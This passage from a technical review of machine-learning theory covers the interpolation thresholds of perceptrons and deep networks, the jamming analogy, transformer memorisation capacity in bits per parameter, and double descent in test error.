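Above 1.49, the examples contain enough information for message passing to recover the teacher's weights. In the two middle ranges, reinforced message passing can still reach dense regions of weight settings with a small training error. So a run that ends with a few errors may have reached a dense region that contains no perfect fit.

### Paths between solutions

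Training may fail to reach even a solution with many neighbours if no path of solutions leads to it. Barbier studies this in the symmetric binary perceptron, where each weighted sum must lie between −κ and κ. The "connected ensemble" consists of chains of solutions, each differing from the next in a vanishing fraction of its weights. Barbier uses the existence of such chains as the criterion for whether algorithms that make small changes can train the model.

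At κ = 1, solutions exist up to 1.82 examples per weight, but chains of solutions disappear at about 0.98. An earlier calculation, which restricted how the solutions along a chain depend on each other, put the limit at 0.74. Barbier argues that overlap-gap estimates are too high because they show only that other solutions exist at every distance, not that a path connects them.

*Ultrametric OGP* (2026) gives a much higher estimate for the same model, with increasingly refined calculations that seem to converge to between 1.59 and 1.60. The two results can be reconciled because Barbier counts one kind of chain, gives every solution along it equal weight, and leaves open whether other weightings would reveal more connected regions. The 0.98 may therefore mark the end of one easy route, and the 1.59 may be an upper limit on what efficient methods can do.

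The gap is largest when κ is small. At κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to about 0.14 examples per weight. Benedetti and colleagues report that the best proven algorithm works up to a density of order κ², and that overlap gaps appear at order κ²·log₂(1/κ). Ignoring constant factors, these densities are 0.0001 and 0.0007. They also report a proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better if finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices is hard, which is an assumption used in cryptography.

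### The dispute over real-valued weights

Training a linear classifier with real-valued weights is a non-convex problem when the margin κ is negative. Annesi and colleagues trained such classifiers by gradient descent at κ = −0.5 with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 weights, allowing up to two million passes through the data. With more weights, the success rate dropped more steeply as α increased, and the drop occurred clearly below the exact α_c. They found the same pattern at κ = −1.5 with up to 300 weights, and in a tree committee machine with 100 ReLU units, for which α_c is 2.65.

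These results depended partly on how the researchers handled the length of the weights. In the committee machine, gradient descent succeeded more often when they reset the length after every step, but in the negative-margin classifier it did better when they let the length vary.

Incremental approximate message passing, which El Alaoui and Sellke adapted to this classifier, can go further than gradient descent. It provably finds solutions all the way to α_c if the overlaps between typical solutions have no gap. Annesi and colleagues calculated that this condition holds up to α_c for margins not too far below zero, so the early failure there is a limitation of gradient descent. For more negative margins, a gap in the overlaps appears before α_c. Part of the region with a gap is still solvable, because one can add examples or raise the margin until the condition holds, and weights that solve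 this harder problem also solve the original one.

Researchers disagree about whether the break-up of dense regions sets the limit for training, as it seems to for binary weights. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, found that the dense regions of the negative-margin classifier also break up shortly before α_c. But the remaining solutions still have many others at every distance from them, and in simulations, training algorithms seemed to find solutions up to the value of α_c the researchers calculated with one step of replica symmetry breaking. They concluded that the break-up does not make the problem hard.

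Annesi and colleagues calculated α_c exactly and found that gradient descent does not reach it, whether or not typical solutions have a gap. They suggest that gradient descent moves toward highly atypical solutions and fails when it can no longer reach them. But the local-entropy calculation does not predict where this happens, because simple algorithms easily exceed the density it gives for real-valued weights.

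The evidence fits an algorithm-dependent limit better than a single barrier for all algorithms. The runs with κ = −1.5 used at most 300 weights, so they are weak evidence about very large systems. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms would also fail before reaching α_c when typical solutions have a gap.

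## Locating the threshold in deep networks by experiment

No formula gives the threshold for a network with several trained hidden layers, so researchers estimate it by training networks of different sizes. The usual procedure keeps the data and the number of layers fixed and changes the width:

1. Choose P training examples and a network wide enough to fit all of them.
2. Train the network and check that it ends with no errors.
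3. Make the hidden layers narrower and train again.
4. Stop when training no longer reaches zero errors within the chosen time, and record the number of weights at that point, N*.

A failed run doesn't prove that no fit exists, so the true minimum number of weights may be smaller than N*, and P/N* is only a lower bound on α_c.

### Random labels

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to random data in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*. They drew random points on a sphere in d dimensions as inputs and gave each point one of two labels with equal probability. The networks were fully connected, with ReLU units and hidden layers of equal width.

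They compared two losses. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). The quadratic hinge loss is half the square of the amount by which y·f(x) falls below a margin, here 1/2, and is zero for any example that reaches the margin. This margin doesn't change whether a fit exists, because the weights can grow freely.

| Setting | Cross-entropy | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
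| Training method | stochastic gradient descent, batches of up to 1,024 examples | Adam (adapts the step size of each weight), all examples at every step |
| Steps | 1 million | 2 million |
| Learning rate | 0.01, then 0.001 for the second half | 0.0001, divided by 10 every 250,000 steps |
| Batch normalisation (rescaling of each unit's input) | yes | no |

After short training runs, networks of every size still made errors on the largest data sets, so N* could not be measured there. With longer runs, the plot of N* against P approached a straight line through the origin. The two losses gave similar results, and the input dimension and number of layers made little difference. Adding layers while keeping the number of weights fixed did not let a network fit more random labels. Some very deep networks can in principle store many labels per weight, but training did not find such solutions.

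Narrowing a network is a coarse way to find the constant of proportionality, because removing one unit from each layer of a network with three hidden layers of 51 units removes about 3% of the weights. Geiger and colleagues measured the constant more finely by varying the number of examples for three fixed networks, which had 2, 3 and 5 hidden layers and about 8,000 weights each. Each run lasted 10 million steps with the hinge loss. Training met every constraint below 2.8 examples per weight and settled at a positive loss above 2.9. Between these values, the runs were still changing when they ended.

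At this ratio, fitting 10,000 random labels takes about 3,500 weights. The ratio of 2.8 is well above the linear classifier's threshold of 2 and somewhat above the 2.5 at which Nishiyama and Ohzeki's trained networks failed, but below 3.8, their calculated upper estimate for a network with one hidden layer. The architectures differ, so this comparison is only rough, but it is consistent with training having missed some perfect fits.

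Geiger and colleagues also found that the transition's location depended slightly on the optimiser, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. Unlike α_c, N* therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data and the architecture. They suggest that the networks that failed to fit every training example were in local minima of the loss.

### The jamming analogy

The name "jamming" comes from the physics of packed particles. Particles that repel each other only when they overlap can all avoid overlapping at low density, so their energy is zero. Above a critical density some must overlap, and the packing becomes rigid.

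In the analogy, the weights correspond to the positions of the particles, each training example to a pair of particles, and fitting an example to separating a pair. The loss is the energy, and the density is P/N. The hinge loss acts like a short-range force because an example has no effect once it reaches the margin, so training stops by itself when all of them have reached it. The cross-entropy loss acts like a long-range force. It is never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing after the network has fitted every example. The experimenter has to choose when to stop, and this choice blurs the transition.

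The hinge loss also makes it possible to count N_Δ, the number of examples that miss the margin, which is a better quantity to track than the number of errors. N_Δ jumps at the transition, while the number of errors rises smoothly from zero, and very slowly at first, because many of the examples that miss the margin are still on the correct side of the decision boundary. In one set of 128 runs with three hidden layers, 37 ended with N_Δ at zero and 74 ended with N_Δ above 0.4 per weight. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, attribute most of the runs in between, which had N_Δ from one to four, to limited numerical precision.

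They also derive limits on the size of the jump, and from these an upper bound on N*:

1. Just past the transition, the loss is almost zero, so each unmet example lies almost exactly at the margin. This gives N_Δ equations for the N weights. If the equations are independent, a solution requires N_Δ to be at most N.
2. Training stops at a minimum, where no small change of the weights lowers the loss. The curvature of the loss there has two parts. One comes from the squared shortfalls and curves upwards in at most N_Δ directions. The other comes from the curvature of the network's output, and it curves downwards in some fraction C₀ of all directions.
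3. At a minimum, the upward part must cancel every downward direction, so N_Δ must be at least C₀N.
4. N_Δ cannot exceed P. If N is larger than P/C₀, there are too few examples to form a minimum with a positive loss, so training cannot get stuck in one.

For tanh units, Geiger and colleagues measured C₀ ≈ 0.43, which gives N* ≤ 2.3P. For ReLU units, a non-rigorous symmetry argument gives C₀ = 1/2, and measurements agree. But a ReLU network's output has kinks, which can hold the weights in place in 21% to 25% of directions without any upward curvature. This weakens the bound to about N* ≤ 4P. For random data, the measured N* is about P/2.8, far below this bound.

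Only weights that affect the output count in the argument. In these networks nearly all do, apart from one redundant weight per hidden ReLU unit. But if the starting weights block the signal at a layer, a network of any size can get stuck.

Baldassi and colleagues object to the idea that poor minima disappear in large networks, but they use the term differently from Spigler and colleagues, who mean minima where some constraints remain unmet. Baldassi and colleagues mean isolated perfect fits, which remain the most numerous kind in their binary model however large it is.

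On random data, the number of unmet constraints per weight jumped to about 0.75 at the threshold. In a linear classifier with N weights, about N examples lie on the decision boundary at the threshold, so the ratio is 1. Packed spheres also have a ratio of 1, with as many contacts as degrees of freedom. Packed ellipses have fewer contacts than degrees of freedom because curvature helps to hold them in place. Geiger and colleagues therefore group deep networks, whose ratio is also below 1, with ellipses.

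The number of examples close to the margin also follows a different law. For spheres, the density of pairs separated by a gap g grows like g^(−0.41) as g shrinks. For examples that have just passed the margin in a deep ReLU network, the exponent is about −0.2, and with tanh units it is about −0.16. Annesi and colleagues report that other researchers found the same exponents as for spheres in tree committee machines with several activation functions. It is unclear why fully connected deep networks differ, and no theory predicts their exponents.

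### Real images and real labels

Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network classified each digit as even or odd. A network that takes all 784 pixels as input has most of its weights in the first layer, so they reduced each image to ten numbers, its coordinates along the ten directions in which the images vary most.

Fitting the images took far fewer weights than fitting random data, and the difference grew with the number of examples. For a network with five hidden layers and about 3,900 weights, the transition fell between 31,000 and 68,000 images, or 8 to 17 per weight. The number of unmet constraints jumped to about 0.5 per weight, compared with 0.75 for random data. As with random data, N* hardly depended on depth.

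For these images, N* grew more slowly than P. Spigler and colleagues leave open whether N* would continue to grow or level off at a finite size, and an experiment with at most 70,000 images cannot show which. If N* did level off, a network of that size could express the even-or-odd rule for any number of images. In the random-features model, the required width also grows more slowly than P for noiseless teacher labels, but not for noisy ones.

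*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) measures the largest number of samples that a network can be trained to fit, with real labels and with random ones. Both fully connected and convolutional networks fitted significantly fewer samples when the labels were random. As the number of classes increased, real labels became harder to fit and random labels became easier. The paper's explanation is that with few classes, random labels force the network to give the same answer to many images that have nothing in common.

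### Solutions at the onset of fitting

Baldassi and colleagues also tested whether training in deep networks starts to succeed at the point where solutions first appear. As with their committee machine, they looked at the overlap between independent solutions, which would approach 1 at the threshold of a convex problem.

Comparing two networks requires care because different weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer. The researchers therefore rescaled both networks to a standard form, then reordered the units of one network, layer by layer, to match the other as closely as possible before calculating the overlap.

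Their first network had five hidden layers and learned to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images, again from ten numbers per image. They trained it with Adam on all the images at once. Some runs started from random orthogonal weights and others from adversarial ones, chosen to lead training towards worse solutions. The network size at which the training error first reached zero differed between the two kinds of start. In both cases, the average overlap between independent solutions was far below 1 at that size. Small random changes to the weights barely affected the training error, even near that size.

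The researchers made one of these robustness measurements near the onset, at about 9,000 weights. This is more than twice as many as would be needed to fit 10,000 random labels at the ratio Geiger and colleagues measured. Real labels should be easier to fit, so the difference probably comes from the training.

The second network had four convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, and one fully connected layer. The number of filters in each convolutional layer was proportional to a width parameter C and doubled from one layer to the next. The researchers trained the network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. Reaching zero errors took a disproportionate amount of computation, so they accepted any network that misclassified at most one image.

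Stochastic gradient descent began to fit the data at C = 50 and Adam at C = 60. The number of weights grows roughly as C², so Adam needed about 44% more weights on the same images and architecture. At least the larger of these sizes must therefore be above the true minimum. If the first layer has C filters, the network has about a million weights at C = 50, or about 20 per image, compared with one weight for every 2.8 random labels in the jamming experiments.

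Close to the onset, the overlaps between independent solutions were again well below 1. Baldassi and colleagues conclude that by the time training succeeds, the network is already past the interpolation threshold and has many different solutions.

The overlaps are good evidence that the problem does not behave like a convex one, but they don't prove that smaller networks have solutions. In the ordinary binary classifier, two typical solutions have an overlap of only 0.56 at the threshold, so solutions can be far apart even as the last of them disappear. Matching the units one layer at a time may also miss the best alignment and make the overlap look smaller than it is. A small overlap doesn't mean that the solutions lie in separate regions either. Huang and Deng review experiments on overparameterised networks in which the loss stayed near zero along the straight line between two solutions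 after the units were reordered.

### From examples to bits

A language model chooses among thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of examples per weight is not comparable with that of a binary classifier. Researchers therefore measure how many bits a model stores per parameter. A random label with V equally likely values carries log₂V bits, and a network that fits P such labels has stored P·log₂V bits. If a network can store C bits per parameter, then

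examples per parameter = C / log₂V.

With two classes, each label carries one bit, so the number of examples fitted per weight equals the number of bits stored per weight. The linear classifier's threshold of 2 is therefore two bits per weight, and the jamming experiments reached about 2.8. With 1,024 classes, each label carries ten bits, so a network that stores two bits per weight can fit only one example for every five weights.

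C depends on the task, so a value measured with one number of classes may not predict the threshold for another. Random labels on images became easier to fit with more classes, even though each label then carries more bits.

### How much transformers memorise

For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture of current language models, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model's predicted probabilities. Since random data contain no pattern to learn, the number of bits saved, compared with the data's original size, is the amount the model memorised.

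As the data set grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the maximum as the model's capacity. Models with 1 to 8 layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps, had a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about one random token for every three parameters, or one 64-token sequence for every 200 parameters.

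Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity. Morris and colleagues describe their values as lower bounds because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

Their measure gives credit for partly learned data, whereas an interpolation threshold requires every example to be right. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured the threshold itself. Their data were random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The model had to predict the object from the subject and the relation. For 11 data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that reached 100% training accuracy and kept it for 50 steps. Each run lasted up to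 40,000 passes through the data, and an automatic search chose the training settings.

The smallest width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, but width alone overstates the model's capacity because the embedding table, which stores one vector for each entity and relation, also grows with the data. At 49,920 facts, the smallest model had a width of 19, with 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers and about 316,000 in the table. Each fact's object was one of 16,640 entities, so identifying it took 14 bits. The model therefore stored about 700,000 bits in 321,000 parameters, which is 2.2 bits per parameter, or about one fact for every six parameters.

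With all parameters counted, the six largest data sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and the five smallest gave 0.72 to 1.80. This ratio levels off as the data sets grow, so the number of parameters needed is again roughly proportional to the number of bits.

Width alone is misleading. In a further experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, but with 144 entities and 64 relations the model needed a width of about 46. The first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8, when all parameters are counted.

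Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied Morris and colleagues' measure to small two-layer transformers that had to predict one random label per example. They found 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier value. The task, models and training all differed, so a single number of bits per parameter does not describe all transformers.

| Model | Random data | Bits per parameter | Examples per parameter |
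|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (theory) | two classes | 2 | 2 |
| Deep ReLU networks, Geiger and colleagues | two classes | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Transformers, Morris and colleagues | tokens, 2,048 values | 3.5 | 0.32 |
| One-layer transformers, Basareh and colleagues | facts, 16,640 values | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Two-layer transformers, Song and Ye | labels, about 115 values | 0.785 | 0.11 |

### How training changes the measured capacity

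Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment while tuning only the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier studies had done. The number of parameters needed outside the embedding table then grew roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of facts. With the full search, it grew as the square of a logarithm. The data and the architecture were the same, so the difference came entirely from training.

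Poor tuning can also hide an effect of the data on the threshold. Some data sets contained facts that followed from others, as when a symmetric relation such as "sibling of" gives two facts for each pair. With full tuning, transformers needed a smaller width for these data sets than for random facts once there were at least 360 facts, but with limited tuning they needed the same width.

The time needed to memorise a data set rises steeply as a model fills up. Song and Ye define the capacity fraction f as the number of bits in the data divided by the model's estimated capacity. Over the range they measured, from 0.02 to 0.51, the number of passes through the data needed to reach 99% training accuracy was about

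12·e^(11.1·f).

A data set that fills a quarter of the model's capacity takes about 200 passes to fit, and one that fills half takes about 3,000. A fixed training time therefore limits the size of the data set a model can fit, even if the model has room for more. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and about 2 bits after 1,000 times.

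At a fixed width of 8, adding layers to the transformers of Basareh and colleagues increased the number of facts they could memorise, but less than proportionally. Limited training time may also explain this result. The one-layer models typically converged after half of the permitted steps, while deeper ones used 77% to 91% of them and were more likely to reach 100% accuracy and then lose it. The measured capacity of the deeper models might therefore rise with longer training.

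Despite these uncertainties, estimates of bits per parameter are precise enough for some uses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the parameter counts of language models whose developers have not published them. Capacity also limits how much of its training text a model can memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training data.

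## Test error around the threshold

Test error is the share of new inputs that a trained classifier mislabels. When researchers add weights to a model and keep the training data fixed, test error often falls at first, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work about three decades earlier by the physicist Manfred Opper and others.

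The peak in test error is tied to the interpolation threshold, but the good performance of very large models is not. Gerace and colleagues point out that the two are independent and that several earlier studies observed one without the other.

### Why logistic regression peaks where the data become separable

Gerace and colleagues compared two losses on the random-features classifier, with sign units, a noiseless teacher, three examples per latent variable and a very small penalty on the length of the weights. With the square loss, which treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to reproduce, the test error peaked at one weight per example, where the model can first reproduce every label exactly. With the logistic loss, it peaked where the data become linearly separable, which is at 0.37 weights per example according to the threshold formula for real-valued weights. With 200 latent variables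 and 600 examples, the logistic peak is therefore at about 221 hidden units and the square-loss peak at 600.

With fewer than 221 units, no weights fit every example, and the logistic loss has its minimum at weights of finite length. At the threshold, essentially one weight direction separates the data, and the examples on the decision boundary determine it. Some of these examples have labels that contradict the best linear rule for the features, so the classifier has to deviate from that rule to fit them.

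By the closed form for the threshold, a classifier that only just fits the data mislabels a fraction 1/α_c of new inputs, which is 37% here. The best linear rule for the same 221 features would mislabel only 25%.

Past the threshold, many directions separate the data, and gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the one with the largest margin. The best linear rule also improves as the layer widens. Gerace and colleagues calculate that an extremely wide layer with the best penalty has a test error of about 16% for the logistic loss and 17% for the square loss.

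Label noise makes the peak higher, according to experiments that *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reviews. The closed form shows the same effect. With ten sign units per latent variable and no noise, a classifier at the threshold mislabels 13% of new inputs, against 8% for the best linear rule. If noise in the teacher's signal changes 10% of the labels, these figures rise to 21% and 13%, and the gap between them grows from about 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points.

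A larger penalty lowers the peak because the classifier no longer has to fit the last few contradictory examples. Gerace and colleagues show this for the square loss in a network with ten features per latent variable, varying the number of examples instead of the width. With a very small penalty, the error peaks at one example per weight, so adding data to a fixed network can increase its error until the number of examples passes the threshold.

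### Why the second descent can be missing

In regression without a penalty, the squared error on new inputs grows without limit at the threshold, so it must fall just past that point. Montanari and colleagues note that a classifier's share of wrong labels cannot grow without limit, so it may keep rising after the threshold. They work out three cases for the classifier with the largest margin.

In the first, the features are independent with equal variance, and the teacher is a linear rule that uses exactly these features. In simulations with 800 weights, the test error past the threshold only rose as the number of weights per example increased, and in theory it approaches 50%. There is no second descent because each added weight comes with a new feature that the teacher also uses, so the rule to be learned gains weights as fast as the model does.

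In the second case, 400 labels depended equally on 800 features, of which the classifier at first received only some. Past the threshold, the error fell until the classifier had all 800 features, then rose as it received irrelevant ones. In the third case, the random-features classifier, the rule stayed fixed while the layer widened. The error fell throughout the region past the threshold and was lowest for very wide layers.

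The margin does not predict which of these patterns will appear. It grew with the number of weights per example in all three cases, including the one where the error rose. A standard margin-based upper bound on the test error was above 100% in every case, so it gave no information.

Whether a peak appears also depends on the measure of test error. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical network trained with a version of the hinge loss. With fewer training examples, the share of new examples it misclassified rose, as expected, but the hinge loss on the same new data had a strong peak at 6.4 parameters per example. For large systems, the theoretical threshold is only 0.5 for binary classification with random labels, so a peak measured in a small device is a poor estimate of α_c.

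According to *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025), Kini and Thrampoulidis found that in high-dimensional linear models, the logistic loss gives a sharper peak in test error than the square loss, with almost no decrease after it.

Far beyond the threshold, different training losses can produce the same classifier. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved that in a linear model with Gaussian features and enough overparameterisation, every training example lies exactly on the margin. The largest-margin classifier is then the shortest weight vector that exactly fits the labels as numbers. They also found regimes where this solution classifies new inputs well but has a squared error no better than that of a constant guess. This can happen because the output has the right sign whenever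 the signal outweighs the noise, even if it is far from its target value.

### Typical, large-margin and averaged solutions

For binary weights, Baldassi and colleagues calculated the test error of perfect fits directly, without assuming a training method. For a new input, the student's output and the teacher's signal are jointly Gaussian in the large-size limit, so the error is the angle between them divided by π:

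ε = (1/π)·arccos(M/√Q_d), with M = μ₁r and Q_d = μ_*² + μ₁²p_d.

Here r is the overlap between the teacher's weights and the student's effective weights on the latent variables, and p_d is the mean square of those effective weights. As before, μ₁ and μ_* are the coefficients of the activation's linear part and of the remainder.

At three examples per latent variable, the error of typical solutions falls steadily, without a peak, as 1/α grows. The same is true of typical solutions with a margin of 0.107, 1 or the largest possible value. These curves include only perfect fits, so they begin at the threshold and don't show whether the error of imperfect classifiers rises on the other side. When the researchers trained a committee machine and a convolutional network, the test error also fell steadily as the number of weights grew.

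At a given width, solutions with a larger margin have a lower error than typical ones, and so does the average of many typical solutions. This average still fits every training example, but its weights are no longer ±1. Its error is

ε = (1/π)·arccos(M/√Q), with Q = μ_*²q + μ₁²p,

where q is the overlap between two typical solutions and p is the overlap between their effective weights. Averaging leaves M unchanged but replaces Q_d with the smaller Q, because the parts on which the solutions disagree cancel out.

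As an example, consider sign units with r = 0.6, p_d = 1, p = 0.5 and q = 0, which are illustrative values, not solutions of the equations. A single solution then has M/√Q_d = 0.48 and mislabels 34% of new inputs, while the average has M/√Q = 0.85 and mislabels 18%. In very wide networks q does tend to zero, so the weight vectors of two typical solutions have almost nothing in common, although both still carry information about the teacher.

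In simulations with 201 latent variables and 20 weights per example, the three methods that reach dense regions of solutions predicted new labels much better than simulated annealing, which finds typical solutions. In very wide networks, the error of focusing belief propagation was close to that of the average.

### When to ask for a margin

One can also average only the solutions with at least some margin κ, and choose κ to minimise the error of this average. Baldassi and colleagues found that the best κ is exactly zero when α is above a certain value α*, and positive when α is below it. Below α*, the model is overparameterised enough that discarding solutions that barely fit the training set improves predictions. Unlike the interpolation threshold, α* does not mark a change in whether solutions exist.

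The formula suggests this is because requiring a margin affects both M and q. The solutions it selects tend to agree better with the teacher, which raises M. Fewer solutions remain, and they are more alike, so q rises and averaging cancels less noise. In a very wide network, q stays close to zero for any fixed margin, so little of the benefit of averaging is lost. Near the threshold, q is already large, and requiring a larger margin removes much of that benefit.

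### How many perfect fits predict well

In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) tested whether nearly all classifiers that fit a training set perfectly also have low test error. They drew 10,000 linear classifiers uniformly at random from all those that fit 350 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, each with 784 pixels. Nearly all of these classifiers labelled at least 95% of new images correctly. For pictures of shirts and trousers, only about 60% of the classifiers reached that accuracy, but nearly all reached 92%.

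Zero training error does not guarantee low test error. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to fit both the real examples and artificial ones built from sign-reversed combinations of them. It labelled all 350 real training images correctly but got almost every new image wrong. The results for random draws therefore depend on how rare such classifiers are.

Theisen and colleagues conjectured that test errors concentrate around one typical value, and Chen and El Alaoui proved it for the case where there are few enough examples per weight. But the typical error need not be low. The earlier theoretical analysis relied on an assumption that holds only if the distance between the two classes grows with the number of dimensions. The digits 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, so they may be close to that favourable case.

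With a fixed distance between the classes, typical perfect fits classify new examples poorly. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in 3,000 dimensions, with its centre one standard deviation from the origin, and there are 30 training examples, or α = 0.01 examples per weight. When α is this small, the equations of Chen and El Alaoui give a typical perfect fit a cosine of about 0.8α, or 0.008, with the best direction. Averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a simple classifier with a cosine of 0.10, about twelve times as large. It almost certainly fits all 30 examples too, because each example contributes a large term to its own score. With so little data, both classifiers are close to chance, with test errors of 49.7% for the typical fit and 46% for the average.

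In simulations with 3,000 weights and up to one example per weight, the advantage of gradient descent and the linear program over a typical perfect fit shrank as the number of examples grew. Therefore, for a linear classifier, the choice among perfect fits matters most far below α_c.

### Structured features

Large random layers have helped in the examples so far, but Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, found that extra width hurts with a certain fixed set of features. The task was to predict a − b modulo 97 from the whole numbers a and b. The features were sine and cosine waves of a and b, and always included the single wave that corresponds to the correct answer. They trained the output weights on 3,763 of the 9,409 possible pairs, with a squared loss and a penalty on the weights. The threshold for this loss is one independent feature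 per example.

| Independent features | Features per example | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,089 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 2,401 | 0.64 | 91% |
| 3,249 | 0.86 | 51% |
| 4,225 | 1.12 | 19% |
| about 6,500 | 1.7 | 7% |

Accuracy on new pairs fell well before the threshold and did not recover after it, so the results show neither a peak in test error at the threshold nor a second descent. With 2,401 features, the model labelled every training pair correctly but got 9% of new pairs wrong. For the first row, the researchers started with the 4,225-feature model and switched off all but 1,089 features, which restored perfect accuracy.

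The extra waves contain no information about the answer. Over all 9,409 pairs they are uncorrelated with the correct wave, but in a sample of 3,763 pairs they overlap with it by chance. The penalty is then smaller when the model spreads the answer over many waves instead of using the correct one. More training does not help, because the solution that minimises the penalised loss is wrong.

Kam and colleagues cite a proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran that a similar overparameterised model with random Gaussian features eventually predicts new data well, long after it has fitted the training set. The ratio of features to examples therefore does not determine the test error on its own. The experiment used one task and one penalty strength. A preliminary run without the penalty suggested that models with many waves may also learn the rule after a long delay.
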